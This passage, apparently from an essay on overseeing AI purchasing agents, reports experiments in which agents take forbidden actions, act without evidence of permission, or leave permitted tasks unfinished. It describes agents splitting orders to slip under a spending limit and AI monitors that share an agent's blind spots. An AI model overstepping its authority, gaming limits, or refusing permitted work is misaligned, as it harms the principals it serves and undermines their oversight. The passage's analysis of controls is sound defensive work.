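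The agents avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of runs and completed the permitted task in 90.4%. They got both versions right in 79.1% of pairs. Models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra avoided 99.1% of forbidden actions but left 15.8% of the permitted tasks unfinished, while Seed 2.1 Turbo avoided only 62.7%. A principal choosing between them would have to consider the harm from unfinished work as well as from breaches.

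Zhao and Lin then ran a separate experiment with six models, in which they removed the records that would have settled whether the action was allowed. The agents went ahead in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records plainly showed that it was forbidden. Of the 100 runs in which an agent acted without the evidence, 61 came from four tasks. Three needed a running total and the fourth needed each person's consent. The worst case was a limit on cross-border data transfers, where agents went ahead in 26 of 36 runs when the evidence was missing, but in only 2 of 18 when it showed they had no permission.

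Zhao and Lin picked out the four tasks after seeing the results, and the gap across the other 23 tasks was small enough to be due to chance. But the finding is directly relevant to the three laptop orders, because a rule on related orders requires a running total. It is a good reason to have the payment software keep that total rather than rely on the agent to calculate it.

The experiment probably makes agents look more dangerous than they would be in a well-run company. Zhao and Lin left out one of the simulated company's checks so that forbidden actions could succeed. A real payment system might have stopped many of them. For rules that software can't check, the list should say that a missing record counts as a refusal.

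An agent that knows the rule may also change its plan to avoid asking. In a scenario from *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent is about to contact an unverified supplier, realises that this breaks a rule, and switches to a verified one. The principal would want that change, but the same habit could lead an agent to split a $12,000 order into three $4,000 orders to stay within a simple $5,000 limit. A principal should therefore let the agent revise the substance of a plan, such as the supplier or the quantity, but have it report any order it has split.

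### Can the reviewer keep up?

A venture investor might receive a few requests a year from each company. An agent can produce hundreds in a day, and people who face a stream of requests may approve dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. If the purchasing agent's work grew fivefold, even the $5,000 threshold would produce 100 requests a month.

Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already deal with volume by approving rules instead of individual actions. The carve-out for repeat orders does this. One careful review of a stationery contract can replace hundreds of hurried reviews of individual orders, but a mistake in that review would affect every order under the contract.

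Alternatively, a second AI system could review each request first. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent it monitors. If both accepted the same false invoice, the second check would only make people more confident in a bad request. A monitor from a different developer, or a simple program that compares the invoice with the supplier's registered bank details, is less likely to make the same mistake.

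The reviewer also needs to see source documents, because summaries can omit important facts. Kurady and colleagues imagine an insurance file that passes through several summaries, each faithful to the one before. The first summary contains five facts that matter to the decision, including a past loss still "under investigation". The underwriter's version contains only one of them, and the underwriter approves an application that the full file would not have supported. A purchasing reviewer should therefore see the supplier's quotation alongside the agent's summary.

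A company can measure its reviewer's catch rate, *r*, by planting false requests. If the reviewer catches 20 of 50, *r* is 40% instead of 80%. The listing test then raises the ordinary threshold to $10,000, because each review is worth half as much. This leaves fewer orders to review, and the company could use the time saved to review them properly, then lower the threshold again if the results improve.

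### Acts that nobody can cancel

A principal can't recall an email that an AI agent has sent, or recover money from a thief who has disappeared. Company law doesn't always reverse unauthorised acts either. A charter can declare an unauthorised share issue void, but the court let ION Geophysical's unauthorised notes stand. An agent, however, can take an irreversible step within seconds of deciding on it, which leaves no time to ask a court for an injunction.

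The best protection is to put a reversible step before the irreversible one. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent may reserve a fare without buying the ticket. They also propose that the more serious an action is, the more certain the agent should be that it has the authority to take it. The purchasing agent could reserve stock for 24 hours, ask for approval, and pay only once approved.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows why an agent's last check of its authority should come just before it commits. In its example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller is another organisation, and the buyer's main recourse is the marketplace's dispute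 process. The paper suggests requiring the agent to confirm before it commits and having the marketplace offer a cooling-off period.

A cooling-off period requires the seller's cooperation, and sellers may charge for it. A $30 right to cancel a $4,000 order would cost less than a $40 review, but the company has to notice the mistake in time to use it.

Some irreversible acts involve no spending, so a money threshold would never catch them. Suppose the agent could email a confidential bid to a competitor by mistake, which would lose the company a contract worth $200,000 in profit. If the chance of that mistake is one in 1,000 each time the agent sends the bid, a review that catches 80% of such mistakes saves an expected $160 and costs $40. The company should therefore list sending a confidential bid by name as an action that needs review.
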